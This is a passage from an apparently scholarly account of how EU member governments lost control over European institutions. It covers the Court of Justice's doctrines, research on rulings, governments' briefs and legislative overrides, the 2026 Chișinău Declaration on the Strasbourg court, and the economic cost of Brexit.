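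Schäfer (2004), in *Beyond the Community Method*, also doubts that the eleven reached the agreement purely by accident. Although the ambitious draft was an accident of the bargaining, Christian democratic parties had considerable influence in the negotiations and wanted some social policy to accompany the common market. If more governments had shared the Conservatives' views, they would not have signed, whatever emergency arose at the conference.

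### Coordination without binding law

When unemployment rose in the early 1990s, governments wanted to show voters that Europe was doing something about it. At a summit in Essen in 1994 they agreed on common objectives, such as training workers and making it cheaper to hire them, but made none of these binding. The governments most sceptical of a European employment policy feared that binding rules would let the Commission interfere in their domestic affairs.

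The Amsterdam Treaty made this approach a regular procedure. Each year the governments agree on guidelines, and each country writes a plan for meeting them. The Council and the Commission then publish a report comparing the results, and the heads of government review it. A country that misses the objectives faces criticism but no penalty, and workers cannot sue over a guideline. At a summit in Lisbon in 2000, governments named the procedure the "open method of coordination", and they soon extended it to more than ten other fields.

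Schäfer presents this as an amendment to Pierson's account. Governments had learned that delegation under the ordinary European procedures tends to produce unwanted results, so they chose a form of cooperation that gives the Commission little power and the Court almost none. Both Pierson and the intergovernmentalists expect governments to set tighter terms for new cooperation, so the change supports Pierson's account only if governments made it because of earlier unwelcome results.

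It is hard to say how much of the change came from learning, because Schäfer's own history suggests other causes. The governments disagreed about what an employment policy should contain, and vague objectives made agreement easier. Party politics mattered as well. Centre-right governments had agreed to binding rules for the single currency at Maastricht, when the left governed only two of the twelve member states. By 1999 social democrats led eleven of fifteen governments, but many were less keen to transfer powers, and some feared that Brussels would get the credit for reducing unemployment. The rules of the single currency also prevented them from using monetary policy to create jobs.

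Governments also continued to adopt binding social laws. Martinsen and Falkner report that during the 1990s governments passed practically all the social legislation still pending from earlier decades, and that about 80 binding measures were in force by 2009. Governments were wary of giving Brussels power over employment policy, but they were willing to keep legislating in fields such as equal treatment, where the Court had already shown how far it could extend a law through interpretation.

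## Noticed but discounted: how the Court of Justice outgrew its mandate

The founders had not imagined that workers would use the equal pay clause in national courts. But three governments saw the danger in the doctrine that made this possible, and argued against it before the Court of Justice announced it in 1963. In *Who Are the "Masters of the Treaty"?*, Alter (1998) argues that governments then let the doctrine stand because politicians and judges have different time horizons. Ministers cared about the immediate effects of a judgment, and the judges made sure that the early judgments did governments little immediate harm.

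### What the Court was for

Governments gave the Court three fairly narrow tasks. The main one was to keep the Commission and the Council within their powers. The Court had begun in the Coal and Steel Community, where its role was to protect firms and states from the High Authority, the Commission's predecessor, much as the Conseil d'État reviews the acts of the French administration. The Court also had to settle disputes about vague European laws. Its third task was to decide whether a member state had broken the treaty when the Commission or another state accused it of doing so.

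Governments deliberately weakened this third task in 1957. The Coal and Steel Community could fine a state or withhold payments from it. Under the new treaty, the Court could only declare that a state had broken the law, and the Commission had to send the state a formal opinion before going to court.

National courts became involved through the preliminary ruling procedure in Article 177. When a case depended on the meaning or validity of a European law, the national judge could pause it and ask the Court of Justice about that law, and the highest national courts had to do so. Suppose a farmer sues after officials refuse a European subsidy. The national judge asks what "producer" means in the regulation, the Court answers, and the national judge decides whether the farmer qualifies. The procedure did not let the farmer ask the Court whether a national law broke the treaty.

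*Between Constraints and Innovation* (Rasmussen 2023) traces the drafting of this article through the archives. In December 1956 Nicola Catalano, the Italian member of a committee of legal experts, proposed that the Court should rule on both the interpretation and the application of European law. Firms could then have challenged national laws before the Court by going through national courts. Within days the committee struck out "application". It did not consider enforcement through private lawsuits, because most members believed that the Commission and the governments would look after firms' interests.

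Catalano wanted only the highest courts to refer questions, since lower courts had been swamping Italy's new constitutional court with them. The committee's other experts opened the procedure to every court because, according to Catalano, they worried about the cost to litigants. The heads of the national delegations approved the article in January 1957 with little discussion.

In a book published the same year, Catalano, who became one of the Court's judges in 1958, suggested that a firm could use the article to get around the weak enforcement procedure. The firm would sue in a national court and raise the European question there. The consequences were therefore not entirely unforeseen. But there is no sign that Catalano's government shared this insight, and the French foreign ministry expected a court rather like the International Court of Justice in The Hague.

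### Direct effect and supremacy

The Court's first major test came when the importer Van Gend en Loos complained that a Dutch tariff had gone up, although Article 12 of the treaty forbade member states to raise tariffs on trade with one another. A Dutch tribunal asked the Court whether the importer could rely on Article 12 directly. The Dutch, Belgian and German governments replied that the question lay outside the Court's powers and that the article bound only states. The Court's advocate general agreed that the article gave individuals no rights.

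In February 1963 the Court ruled for the importer. It held that Article 12 had direct effect, meaning that individuals could rely on it in a national court even if no national law had implemented it. The judges reasoned that the Community was a "new legal order" for whose benefit the states had limited their sovereignty.

*Costa v ENEL* followed in 1964, after Italy nationalised its electricity industry. The Italian Constitutional Court had just held that a later Italian statute prevails over the treaty. The Court of Justice ruled that European law prevails over any national law, including a later one, a doctrine known as supremacy.

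Neither doctrine would have achieved much alone. Direct effect gave the importer a right, but a parliament could have cancelled it by passing a new statute if the treaty had not also been supreme. Supremacy without direct effect would have left only the Commission and the governments able to invoke the treaty. Together, they allowed an importer to sue in a local court, have the judge refer a question to Luxembourg, and then ask the same judge to set the national law aside.

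The Court still respected the wording of Article 177, because it never formally ruled on the national law. It described the kind of law that would be incompatible with the treaty and left the national judge to draw the conclusion. Federico Mancini, one of its judges, later wrote that the Court led the national judge "hand in hand as far as the door".

### Announce now, apply later

Alter takes her description of the tactic from the legal scholar Trevor Hartley. The Court states a new principle in general terms, adds some qualifications, and may find a reason not to apply it to the case at hand. If few governments protest, it repeats the principle in later cases and gradually drops the qualifications. By the time the principle harms a government's interests, it is settled law, and the judges can say they are following precedent.

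*Costa* fits this pattern well. As Alter tells it, the Court found that the nationalisation did not break European law. Italy therefore had no judgment to defy or to ask the other governments to overturn. *Van Gend en Loos* fits less well because the Dutch government lost, though only in a dispute about a tariff.

The judges did hold something back in that case. Rasmussen, in *The Origins of a Legal Revolution*, describes a memorandum by Alberto Trabucchi, an Italian judge who had just joined the Court. Trabucchi urged his colleagues to establish direct effect but leave supremacy aside for the time being, because it would raise constitutional problems in Germany and Italy. The memorandum is valuable evidence because scholars usually have to infer a court's strategy from its judgments.

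The Commission helped the Court. Former officials told Alter that the Commission brought cases that would develop principles national courts could use and avoided ones that would arouse political passions.

Alter thinks the governments understood the threat despite the legal language. Their lawyers had argued against both doctrines, and anyone could see what a permanent limit on sovereignty might mean. But in the 1960s the danger was remote. National courts referred few questions, there was little European law to enforce, and the highest courts in Italy and France refused to put it above national statutes. Governments also expected to be able to veto any new European law they disliked. Alter adds that any later trouble would be "for another elected official to face".

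In Alter's account, then, governments could wait either because they doubted that national courts would accept the doctrine or because they had short time horizons. Suppose a government would lose 10 units by attacking the doctrine today, or 100 units in twenty years if it did not attack and national courts accepted the doctrine. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the later loss is equivalent to about 38 units today, so a far-sighted government would attack if it were certain that the courts would accept the doctrine. If it thought the chance of acceptance was one in five, the expected loss would be only about 7.5 units, and it would sensibly wait. A minister who looked only four years ahead would wait in either case.

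Governments' inaction in the 1960s fits both explanations, impatience and the difficulty of acting. Protecting themselves was easy when they had to decide the Court's role in interpreting their 1968 convention on recognising one another's court judgments. They took nearly three years to agree, and their 1971 protocol allowed only a list of high courts to refer questions. Fritz (2015), in *The First Member State Rebellion?*, found in the archives that government experts had set out to limit the procedure. This alarmed the Court, and some of its members repeatedly urged national decision-makers to keep the wording of Article 177. By then at least some officials were looking well ahead. Governments restricted a new power and left the old one alone, as they later did at Amsterdam, which suggests that the difficulty of acting mattered as well as impatience.

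### The German tax refunds

A German tax dispute best illustrates the argument about time horizons. Germany charged a tax on imports to match its turnover tax on domestic goods. In the *Lütticke* case of 1966, the Court held that importers could rely on Article 95, which bans discriminatory taxes on imports. Importers then filed hundreds of thousands of refund claims.

The Finance Ministry declared the judgment invalid and instructed customs officials and tax courts to ignore it. The lower tax courts refused and examined in each case whether the tax was discriminatory. Lawyers published articles accusing the government of intimidating claimants, and members of the German parliament asked how the order could be consistent with the rule of law.

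The Ministry of Economics then arranged a test case in which it argued that Article 97 governed the tax instead of Article 95, and that Article 97 gave individuals no rights. The Court of Justice agreed, so the claimants could no longer sue, which solved the government's money problem.

But the German government had won by arguing that a different article applied, which left the ruling on Article 95 intact. Litigants later used that ruling as a precedent against Germany and other member states. The government needed to stop the refunds. If it had been concerned mainly with future obligations, it would have fought over Article 95.

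### Why ignoring the Court stopped working

The Finance Ministry's first response would probably have succeeded a few years earlier. The Court could not impose penalties, so a government that disliked a judgment could tell its officials to carry on as before or claim that its policy already complied. Once national courts applied the Court's rulings, a government that ignored them was also disobeying its own judges. Passing a new statute would not help, because the judges would set that aside too.

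Governments also lost control over which disputes reached the Court. Stone Sweet (2010) points out in *The European Court of Justice and the judicialization of EU governance* that courts normally cannot start cases themselves and gain no influence if nobody brings any. Before direct effect, the Court depended on the Commission and the governments to accuse a state of breaking the treaty, and they could settle the matter quietly. Afterwards, any importer or worker with a grievance could start the process. The Court came to hear cases about grants for foreign students and about guides that Irish student groups had published on getting an abortion in Britain.

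This change took longer in some countries than in others, and the Italian Constitutional Court took more than a decade to accept supremacy. Alter expects the mechanism to fail where national courts command little respect or where nobody can take an international court's ruling to a domestic judge, so other international courts would not automatically become as powerful.

### De Gaulle's request

Governments could still try to change the Court's powers by treaty. According to Michel Debré, a former French prime minister, de Gaulle asked for such a revision in 1968. Alter reports that the other governments did not want to renegotiate the treaty, least of all at France's request, so the judges had little to fear. By then the German courts had shown they would enforce *Lütticke* against their own government.

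The evidence for this episode is thin. Alter takes Debré's remark, made in a discussion of a French bill, from a 1986 book. Jean-Jacques de Bresson, the French lawyer on the committee that drafted Article 177, wrote that he never heard de Gaulle mention the Court. Both statements could be true, since de Bresson would not have heard everything de Gaulle said. If Debré was right, one government objected to the Court's growing powers but could not act alone. We still would not know whether the other five shared the objection and disliked only the government raising it.

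### Did governments object at all?

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast argued in 1993 that the Court stays close to the interests of the most powerful governments. Their reasons were that judges want to be reappointed, that many will want government jobs after they leave the Court, and that governments might curb the Court's powers. They also thought the Court was useful to governments because it caught states that cheated on the common market. In 1995 Garrett added that governments had neither changed nor evaded the legal system, so it must serve their interests.

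Alter objects that this last step is circular, because it treats inaction as proof of consent. Her interviews also suggest that the appointment power is weak. Only France and Germany appeared to have chosen judges to restrain the Court, and its votes are secret, so a government cannot know whether its judge complied. Governments that wanted stricter enforcement against cheating in 1957 could have kept the fines of the Coal and Steel Community. They later gave the Court the power to impose financial penalties, which does not depend on private litigants.

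Her evidence about what governments intended comes mainly from interviews and ratification debates. Between 1992 and 1994 she interviewed two of the treaty's negotiators and a former commissioner, who confirmed that only the Commission and the member states were meant to accuse a state of breaking the treaty. Speakers in the ratification debates in France, Germany and Italy made the same assumption. But the interviews took place about 35 years after the negotiations, and governments had reason to reassure their parliaments in 1957.

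The drafts that Rasmussen examined are better evidence, because they date from the negotiations and show that the committee removed the wider power. But the committee took no minutes, and the main surviving report of its debate contradicts the drafts in places. In a German study of 2015, Hauke Delfs argues instead that the founders had already accepted that the treaty would take immediate effect in national law. If so, *Van Gend en Loos* carried out their bargain. Rasmussen replies that Delfs overlooks the importance of removing "application". Delfs's reading is also hard to reconcile with the fact that three of the six original member governments told the Court in 1962 that the treaty had no such effect.

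Even a government's argument in court may not reflect what it wants. Rasmussen attributes the German objection to an administrative mix-up, since German negotiators had earlier favoured a strong court. By the 1990s the Court's main defenders against Britain and France were Germany and the Benelux countries, largely the same governments that had argued against direct effect. Small states benefit from a court in which each judge has one vote.

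Alter writes that governments collectively would not agree to this legal system today. A single government's refusal would be enough to make that true, and the same applies to Moravcsik's similar remark. Britain and France apparently faced a lasting gap in control, but Alter's evidence does not show that most governments did.

The archives also complicate the idea that the Court, like any agent, wanted more power. According to Rasmussen, the seven judges in *Van Gend en Loos* split four to three in favour of direct effect, with the president, the German judge and the judge in charge of the case opposed. The majority depended on two judges who had arrived in 1962, Trabucchi and Robert Lecourt, a French politician who supported European integration. Rasmussen thinks that without Lecourt the Court would most likely have rejected direct effect. The Court's own archive was closed, so this reconstruction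 relies on Trabucchi's memorandum, which his grandson reproduced in a dissertation, and on an interview with a former assistant to two of the judges.

France had nominated Lecourt, for reasons that remain unclear. If Rasmussen is right, de Gaulle's government paid too little attention to the appointment and so helped create the doctrine it later resented.

### The Portuguese judges

The Court of Justice used the same tactic in a more recent case. During the euro crisis Portugal cut public salaries, including those of judges, and a judges' union argued that this violated judicial independence. A Portuguese court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which found the pay cut lawful in 2018. But it also ruled that every member state must protect the independence of all national courts that may have to decide questions of European law, which in practice means almost all of them.

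The treaty article that the Court of Justice relied on in its 2018 ruling requires states to provide "remedies sufficient to ensure effective legal protection" and does not mention independence. Seierstad, in *The Obligation to Establish and Uphold Judicial Independence under Article 19(1) TEU*, explains that the judges wanted to use this article because the Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees independent courts only where a state is implementing European law, so it did not reach most national reforms of the judiciary. When Hungary forced many judges out by lowering their retirement age, the Court had to treat the matter as age discrimination. Seierstad notes that a minority of lawyers, including one of the Court's advocates general, think the 2018 ruling established little that was new.

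Michal Ovádek, a political scientist who has studied the ruling, discussed it in *The Politics of the European Court of Justice*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics. He thinks the Court was looking for a suitable case, and its president later said as much fairly openly. Most governments did not realise how important the case would be, so Hungary and Poland, which had the most to lose, did not intervene. The Commission then used the principle against Poland, whose government had been weakening the courts since 2015. When Poland refused to abolish a chamber for disciplining judges, the Court fined it €1 million a day.

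The steps closely match Hartley's description. The government won the dispute over money, the principle survived, and another government bore the consequences later. But most of the governments of 2018 had missed the distant consequences, so they had not weighed them and put them off. In 1962, three governments had seen the issue and argued it before the judgment. A court can therefore use the tactic on governments that are short-sighted or merely inattentive.

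Ovádek's research also supports part of Garrett and Weingast's argument. When governments state a position in a case, the Court is more likely to side with the larger group, and he believes the Court expected most governments to welcome the 2018 principle. They had been reluctant to act against Poland themselves, partly because they might need its vote or later face similar action. The governments and the Parliament later cited the ruling in a law that lets the Union withhold money from states that violate the rule of law. Poland and Hungary had lost control of the question, but most other governments had got a result they wanted.

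## Can governments reverse an institution by law? The evidence on overrides

Governments can respond to an unwelcome court ruling with an override, a change to a law or treaty that undoes or limits the ruling's effect. Scharpf thought governments could hardly ever do this, even when the Court had only interpreted an ordinary law. Tsebelis and Garrett expected judges to fear overrides once a qualified majority could pass one. If they were right, rulings should lean towards what governments want. Researchers tested this prediction first and only later began to count overrides.

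### Do rulings follow governments' briefs?

Member governments may send the Court a written brief, called an observation, even in cases they are not party to. Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008), in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, used these briefs to measure what governments wanted in cases from 1987 to 1997. They split each case into legal issues and recorded whether the Court ruled for the plaintiff or the defendant on each. They then compared the governments on the two sides, weighting each government by its share of the votes in the Council.

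For most of that period, the twelve governments had 76 votes between them, and a qualified majority needed 54. If France (10 votes) and Denmark (3) supported the plaintiff and the Netherlands (5) supported the defendant, the plaintiff would have net support of 10 + 3 − 5 = 8 votes, or about 11 per cent of the total.

Judges might fear that governments will jointly override a ruling, or that a government that lost will ignore it. Other governments' opinions matter in the second situation too, because those governments can press the loser to comply. Carrubba and colleagues therefore expected briefs to carry more weight when a government was a party to the case.

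The results mostly matched the predictions. The more net support a plaintiff had in the briefs, the more likely the Court was to rule for it, even when no government was a party. When a government was a party, the effect of the briefs generally more than doubled. Carrubba and colleagues concluded that the Court worries more about disobedience than about overrides, which makes sense because a government can disobey without anyone's agreement. In cases that accused a state of breaking European law, briefs supporting the accusation made a ruling against the state more likely, but briefs defending the state had no detectable effect. Carrubba and colleagues also expected the Court to worry less about disobedience in preliminary rulings, which national judges apply, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm this.

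Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, analysed the same data and concluded that the threat of override was not credible. They also argued that disobedience does not paralyse the legal system, because a state that ignores European law gives others a reason to sue, and their lawsuits give the Court more occasions to rule. The few times governments tried to nullify a controversial ruling, the Court continued in the same direction. In their view, neofunctionalism beat intergovernmentalism "in a landslide". Carrubba and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Role of the European Court of Justice in European Integration* (2012) that they had retested the neofunctionalist predictions and found no support for them.

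Part of the disagreement is about how much opposition amounts to a threat. Most cases attract few briefs, so the opposition governments put on paper almost always falls far short of a qualified majority. In the example, even the plaintiff's 13 votes are far below the 54 required. Stone Sweet and Brunell conclude that judges had nothing to fear. For Carrubba and colleagues, the briefs need only indicate that a hostile coalition has become more likely, and a statistical model can detect that effect even if no case comes near the threshold.

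The correlation might also have nothing to do with fear. As Carrubba and colleagues acknowledged, a plaintiff with a strong legal argument will tend both to attract supporting briefs and to win. The data also do not directly show whether governments restrained the Court's expansion of European law, because they record wins for plaintiffs, and a plaintiff may be an importer attacking a national tax or a government attacking the Commission.

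### Judges who cannot predict the reaction

Later research dealt with some of these problems. In *Coding observations of the Member States and judgments of the Court*, Naurin, Cramér and colleagues (2013) compiled data on preliminary rulings from 1997 to 2008, recording whether each government, and then the Court, favoured more European integration. In *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty*, Larsson and Naurin (2016) used these data to study how judges behave when they are unsure how governments will react.

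Judges who could predict every government reaction would never be overridden, but uncertain judges pay attention to briefs and still get some cases wrong. An invented example shows why. Suppose judges want a regulation to be as strict as possible, and governments will return it to level 5 if the judges exceed a certain limit. The judges think this limit is equally likely to be 6, 7 or 8. If they choose 6, they are certain to get 6. If they choose 7, they can expect 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 5, or about 6.3, and if they choose 8, only 1/3 × 8 + 2/3 × 5 = 6. They do best to choose 7, although governments will override them one time in three. Now suppose several hostile briefs persuade the judges that there is a two-thirds chance that the limit is 6 and a one-third chance that it is 7. The expected level from choosing 7 falls to about 5.7, so they choose 6 instead.

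Larsson and Naurin found a strong correlation between governments' positions and the Court's rulings. The correlation remained after they controlled for the positions of the Commission and the advocate general, whose independent opinion is a rough guide to the legal merits of a case.

König and Eschenwecker (2025), in *The European Court of Justice and legal European integration*, suggest that governments' positions have a small effect on the Court's rulings. They examined 3,931 legal issues from 1995 to 2011 and estimated how rulings would change if governments' net position moved in either direction by the weight of two large and two medium-sized states. When the Commission and the advocate general both favoured more integration, moving governments from the hostile to the friendly position raised the probability of an integrationist ruling only from 74 to 81 per cent. When neither took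 a clear side, the same move raised it from 5 to 26 per cent. Governments therefore had the most influence when the Commission and the advocate general gave the Court no clear guidance, but even then an ambiguous ruling was the most likely result.

These figures may understate governments' influence, because some of it could pass through the Commission and the advocate general. König and Eschenwecker cite research suggesting that the Commission adjusts its positions to what governments want, and the advocate general reads the governments' briefs before writing an opinion. Neither always pushed for integration. The Commission argued for limiting national sovereignty in 28 per cent of cases and for preserving it in 21 per cent.

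Political risk may also affect how the Court handles a case. *Delegation, Compliance, and Judicial Decision Making in the Court of Justice* (Cheruvu and Krehbiel 2022) argues that the Court avoids giving cases to small panels of judges when governments seem likely to disobey the result, and the Court's use of panels supports this argument.

### Political and constitutional overrides

The Court's rulings alone cannot show whether governments can realistically override it, because a Court that avoided every override would leave a similar record to one that governments could not override. Larsson (2020), in *Political and constitutional overrides*, looked for actual overrides and argued that scholars disagreed about how often overrides happen largely because they used the word differently.

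A political override is any law or treaty change that materially alters a ruling's effect on policy. A constitutional override challenges and reduces the court's mandate. Suppose a court rules that foreign students are entitled to grants. A political override would change the rules on grants, while a constitutional override would remove education from the court's jurisdiction. Judges with no strong opinions about student grants might not mind the first, but the second would trouble any judge who cared about the court's authority.

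Some legal scholars, such as Gareth Davies, argue that a legislature does not override the Court when it amends its own law while respecting the Court's reading of the treaty. Stone Sweet and Brunell count only changes that nullify a ruling. Scholars who think overrides matter, such as Garrett, have used much broader definitions.

Political overrides differ in how much they change. Larsson asks what would happen to a future plaintiff in the same position. If the plaintiff would now lose, the override has nullified the ruling. If the plaintiff would still win, but win less, the override has modified it. An override can also insulate a neighbouring field, leaving the original ruling in place but preventing courts from applying the same reasoning there.

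### The 27 most contested rulings

Larsson selected the cases from 1997 to 2008 in which the Court ruled for more integration despite opposition from governments holding at least 30 per cent of the Council's votes, roughly the combined weight of Germany, France and Britain. Larsson found overrides in seven of these 27 cases.

| Ruling | What the Court decided | What later legislation did | Effect |
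|---|---|---|---|
| *Grzelczyk* (2001) | Students from other member states could claim social support | Allowed states to refuse aid to students without permanent residence | Nullified |
| *Bidar* (2005) | The same principle covered help with students' living costs | The same directive | Nullified |
| *Watts* (2006) | Patients could claim the full cost of hospital care abroad | Capped repayment at the cost of care at home | Nullified |
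| *Laval* (2007) | Unions could not use industrial action to demand more than minimum pay for posted workers | Replaced "minimum rates of pay" with "remuneration" | Modified |
| *Kreil* (2000) | Equality law applied to the exclusion of women from the army | Exempted armed forces from new rules on age discrimination | Insulated a neighbouring field |
| *SECAP* (2008) | States could not automatically reject very low bids for public works | Gave social and environmental concerns more weight in public contracts | Insulated a neighbouring field |
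| *Ninni-Orasche* (2003) | Even a very short job could give someone the rights of a worker | Generally required a year's work to keep those rights | Left plaintiffs worse off than before the case |

The last case shows that a victory in court can backfire. Governments had accepted that short jobs could count, and objected only to the Court's approach to deciding whether the plaintiff had become unemployed voluntarily. They responded with a general requirement that would have excluded her altogether. People who lost a job involuntarily in their first year kept the status for at least six months.

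The count of seven overrides is somewhat high. Governments adopted the directive on students in April 2004, almost a year before the Court decided *Bidar*, so they cannot have been responding to that judgment, although the case was already pending. Larsson also calls the classification of *SECAP* less clear. But he chose the 30 per cent threshold partly to keep the number of cases manageable, and a lower one might have revealed more overrides.

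Attempts to override the Court's rulings could also fail. In *Jaeger*, the Court counted all the time that on-call doctors spent at the hospital as working time. The European Parliament blocked a proposal to change this, the kind of obstacle Tsebelis and Garrett had predicted.

### *Watts* and *Laval*

Yvonne Watts, a British patient facing a wait for a hip replacement, had the operation in France and asked the National Health Service to pay. The Court held that patients could be entitled to have their own health system pay for hospital treatment in another member state. If the treatment cost more than it would at home, the home system had to pay the full amount, and the Court did not accept concern about that system's finances as a reason to refuse.

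Governments replied with a directive in 2011. If an operation costs €4,000 at home and €6,000 abroad, the health system would pay the full €6,000 under the ruling as Larsson describes it, but under the directive it pays €4,000 and the patient pays the other €2,000. The directive also gives governments more room to restrict reimbursement when they need to plan hospital budgets. Larsson counts the directive as a nullification because the British authorities could have used the new rules to refuse Watts's claim, but he admits that the case is hard to classify, since they could not refuse every claim.

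The directive left in place the principle that the treaty covers hospital care. Only Britain, Ireland, Finland and the Commission had opposed that principle in court, while France and Belgium had supported it. Governments therefore corrected the expensive part of the ruling and left the Court's authority over health care intact. The directive shows that governments could change much of what the Court's health rulings cost without amending the treaty, although earlier work on those rulings had described governments as trapped.

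*Laval* involved a Latvian company that sent its workers to a building site in Sweden. A Swedish union took industrial action to make the company sign a collective agreement. The Court held that European law prevented the union from using such action to demand wages above minimum rates, or conditions on matters such as working hours and holidays beyond those required by national law. It also ruled against a Swedish law that protected Swedish collective agreements from industrial action but not agreements signed abroad.

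More than ten years later, governments and the Parliament amended the directive on posted workers. They replaced "minimum rates of pay" with "remuneration", which made it easier for unions to demand the wages local workers received. They did not change the law on the other two points. The amendment came too late to help workers posted to Sweden in 2010, and it benefits those posted today mainly in pay.

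Both rulings had relied partly on the treaty, so ordinary legislation should not have been able to override them. In practice, the Court often reads the treaty differently once legislation covers a subject. In *Laval*, it cited a new directive as its reason for departing from its earlier approach. Several of the laws in Larsson's sample later came before the Court, which did not strike them down for conflicting with the treaty. Larsson also cites a finding that about two-thirds of the Court's cases involve no interpretation of the treaty. The unanimity needed to amend the treaty therefore protects fewer of the Court's rulings than a simple division between laws and treaties suggests.

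But a directive can correct the Court's reading of the treaty only if the Court later accepts the correction. Governments learned this when the *Barber* ruling defeated their 1986 directive on pensions.

### Amending the treaty after *Grogan* and *Kalanke*

Governments avoid that risk when they amend the treaty itself. Besides the Barber Protocol, Larsson lists two occasions when they did this in response to a ruling. In *Grogan* (1991), the Court held that abortion was a service under the treaty. The Irish student groups in the case lost anyway, because they had no commercial connection with the British clinics they publicised. Ireland then obtained a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty stating that the European treaties would not affect its constitutional ban on abortion.

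*Grogan* fits poorly with Alter's argument that governments overlook a new principle when the immediate result does them no harm. The Court had announced a principle and declined to apply it, as in *Costa*, yet Ireland saw the danger and acted within months. Abortion mattered so much to Irish voters that the ruling's distant consequences were already a political problem. The other governments could also agree easily, because the protocol exempted one country on one subject and left their own relations with the Court unchanged.

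*Kalanke* (1995) concerned a programme in the German city of Bremen that gave women priority over equally qualified men for jobs in which women were under-represented. The Court found it unlawful. Governments added a paragraph in the Amsterdam Treaty that expressly allowed such measures.

Larsson treats the changes after *Barber* and *Kalanke* as political overrides, since each dealt with a particular policy and did not change the Court's powers. The protocol after *Grogan* is harder to classify. It exempted a subject from European law in one member state, so one could call it a small constitutional override. Stone Sweet and Brunell do not count any of the three changes as overrides, because none nullified the ruling.

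### Correcting policy and recovering authority

The sample of 27 cases, which included seven overrides, required opposition from only 30 per cent of the votes, while an override of an ordinary law needed about 70 per cent and usually the Parliament's consent. Many of the other rulings may therefore have stood because most governments were content with them. Larsson also deliberately chose an unrepresentative sample, so it offers little evidence of how often governments override the Court in general.

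For policy, the evidence weakens Pierson's claim that unwelcome results are hard to undo. Governments limited the cost of foreign students and patients by ordinary legislation, without waiting for unanimity, even though people had begun to rely on the rulings. However, the corrections could be slow, and governments that objected to a ruling had to accept it in the meantime.

The Court's authority has proved much more durable. None of the seven overrides reduced its mandate, even though governments had often argued in those cases that European law did not cover the subject. Some of the new laws confirmed part of what the Court had said. Legislation that followed *Grzelczyk*, for instance, restricted students' aid but also adopted the principle that people must not automatically lose the right of residence for applying for social assistance. A government that votes for such a compromise gets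 relief from a particular cost but also helps establish that the subject belongs to European law.

This pattern fits Pierson's account, but it does not prove that most governments wanted to reduce the Court's powers. Larsson's dissertation, *Minoritarian Activism*, argues that the Court can defy a majority of governments only when at least a minority supports it. On this view, the Court's power comes from divisions among governments, and the risk of a backlash grows as they unite. An unhappy majority may then have lost control to an alliance of the judges and a minority of governments.

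### The campaign over the European Court of Human Rights

Governments in dispute with the European Court of Human Rights over migration have no ordinary legislation to amend. The court, based in Strasbourg, is separate from the Court of Justice. It belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, and interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. The states have no common legislature that can correct its readings of the Convention, so governments that dislike them must persuade the judges or amend the Convention, which normally requires every state to ratify the change.

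In May 2025 nine governments, led by Denmark and Italy, published a letter criticising the Strasbourg court's rulings on migration. They complained that the rulings left states too little freedom to decide whom to expel, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure*. *Committee of Ministers* (Kanstinger, 2026) reports that justice ministers met in Strasbourg that December and called for a common approach. On 15 May 2026, foreign ministers from all 46 Council of Europe states adopted a political declaration by consensus in Chişinău, Moldova.

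The declaration gave the critics some of what they wanted. *Dozens of European nations sign off on new interpretation of rights convention* (McNeil and McGrath, 2026) describes it as a new interpretation of how the Convention applies in migration cases, including to deportation centres that states set up in other countries. According to Reuters' *Ministers adopt new interpretation of migrants' rights in European legal system* (2026), it could make some deportations easier, and the declaration's critics say it will weaken human rights protections.

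Legally, however, the Chișinău Declaration "changes nothing" (Jha 2026, *Soft Words, Hard Borders*). It creates no new obligations and does not amend the Convention. It also reaffirms that states must obey the court's judgments unconditionally and that the court is the authoritative interpreter of the Convention (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *The Chișinău Declaration Between State Sovereignty and the protection of human rights*). Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, could therefore welcome it in a Council statement as a signal of firm support for the court.

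The text changed no law or treaty, so by Larsson's definitions it is neither a political nor a constitutional override. It resembles the briefs that Carrubba and colleagues studied, except that all 46 governments signed it. It also fits Alter's expectation that governments will try to influence a trustee by arguing in public about what the law means. The text criticizes the court's approach but supports its independence, perhaps because it needed consensus and any government could have refused to sign a harsher version. Another possible explanation is that governments wanted different rulings but not a weaker court.

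The argument continued after Chişinău. In November 2026 Berset warned against sidelining human rights in the crackdown on migration (Euronews, *Council of Europe chief warns against eroding migrant human rights*, 2026). He also insisted that the deportation centres, or "return hubs", must comply with the Convention (Council of Europe, *Alain Berset calls for "return hubs" to be compatible*, 2026). If a migrant challenges a transfer to one of these centres, the Strasbourg judges will decide how much weight to give the declaration.

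## Can governments afford to leave? Withdrawal, paralysis and expiry

A government that lacks the votes to change an institution can still leave it, usually without anyone's consent. Pierson accepted in 1994 that members of the European Community were free to leave, but thought the rising cost of doing so had made it "virtually unthinkable". Threats to leave were therefore losing force too, which weakened an unhappy government's bargaining position. Britain has since tested this argument by leaving the European Union.

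### How Britain left

The European treaties had no exit clause until 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty added Article 50. A member state that wants to leave gives notice, and its membership ends two years later unless a withdrawal agreement sets another date or all the governments agree to an extension. In December 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the state may cancel its notice without the others' consent. Governments need unanimity to recover a power together, but under Article 50 they need it to postpone an exit, so the departing state leaves if they cannot agree on anything.

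In January 2013 the prime minister, David Cameron, promised a referendum on EU membership if the Conservatives won the next election. They won, and on 23 June 2016 the country voted to leave by 51.9 to 48.1 per cent. Cameron's successor, Theresa May, gave notice in March 2017 and reached a draft agreement in November 2018, but the House of Commons rejected it three times. Britain and the EU postponed the departure date, May resigned, and Boris Johnson renegotiated the agreement and won an election in December 2019. Britain left on 31 January 2020 but stayed in the single market and customs union until the end of that year. On 24 December the two sides concluded a trade agreement that avoided tariffs and quotas, but firms still faced new checks and paperwork.

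### What leaving cost

*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by the end of 2025 Brexit had reduced Britain's economic output by 6 to 8 per cent, investment by 12 to 13 per cent, and employment and productivity by 3 to 4 per cent each.

They used two methods. In the first, they compared Britain with 33 other countries before and after the referendum, weighting those countries in five different ways. In the second, they compared British firms that had depended heavily on the European Union for sales, supplies or workers with firms that had not. The country comparison generally gave larger losses, but it cannot fully separate the effects of Brexit from those of the pandemic, which struck in the middle of the process. The firm comparison probably understates the damage, because firms with no European business also suffered when their customers did.

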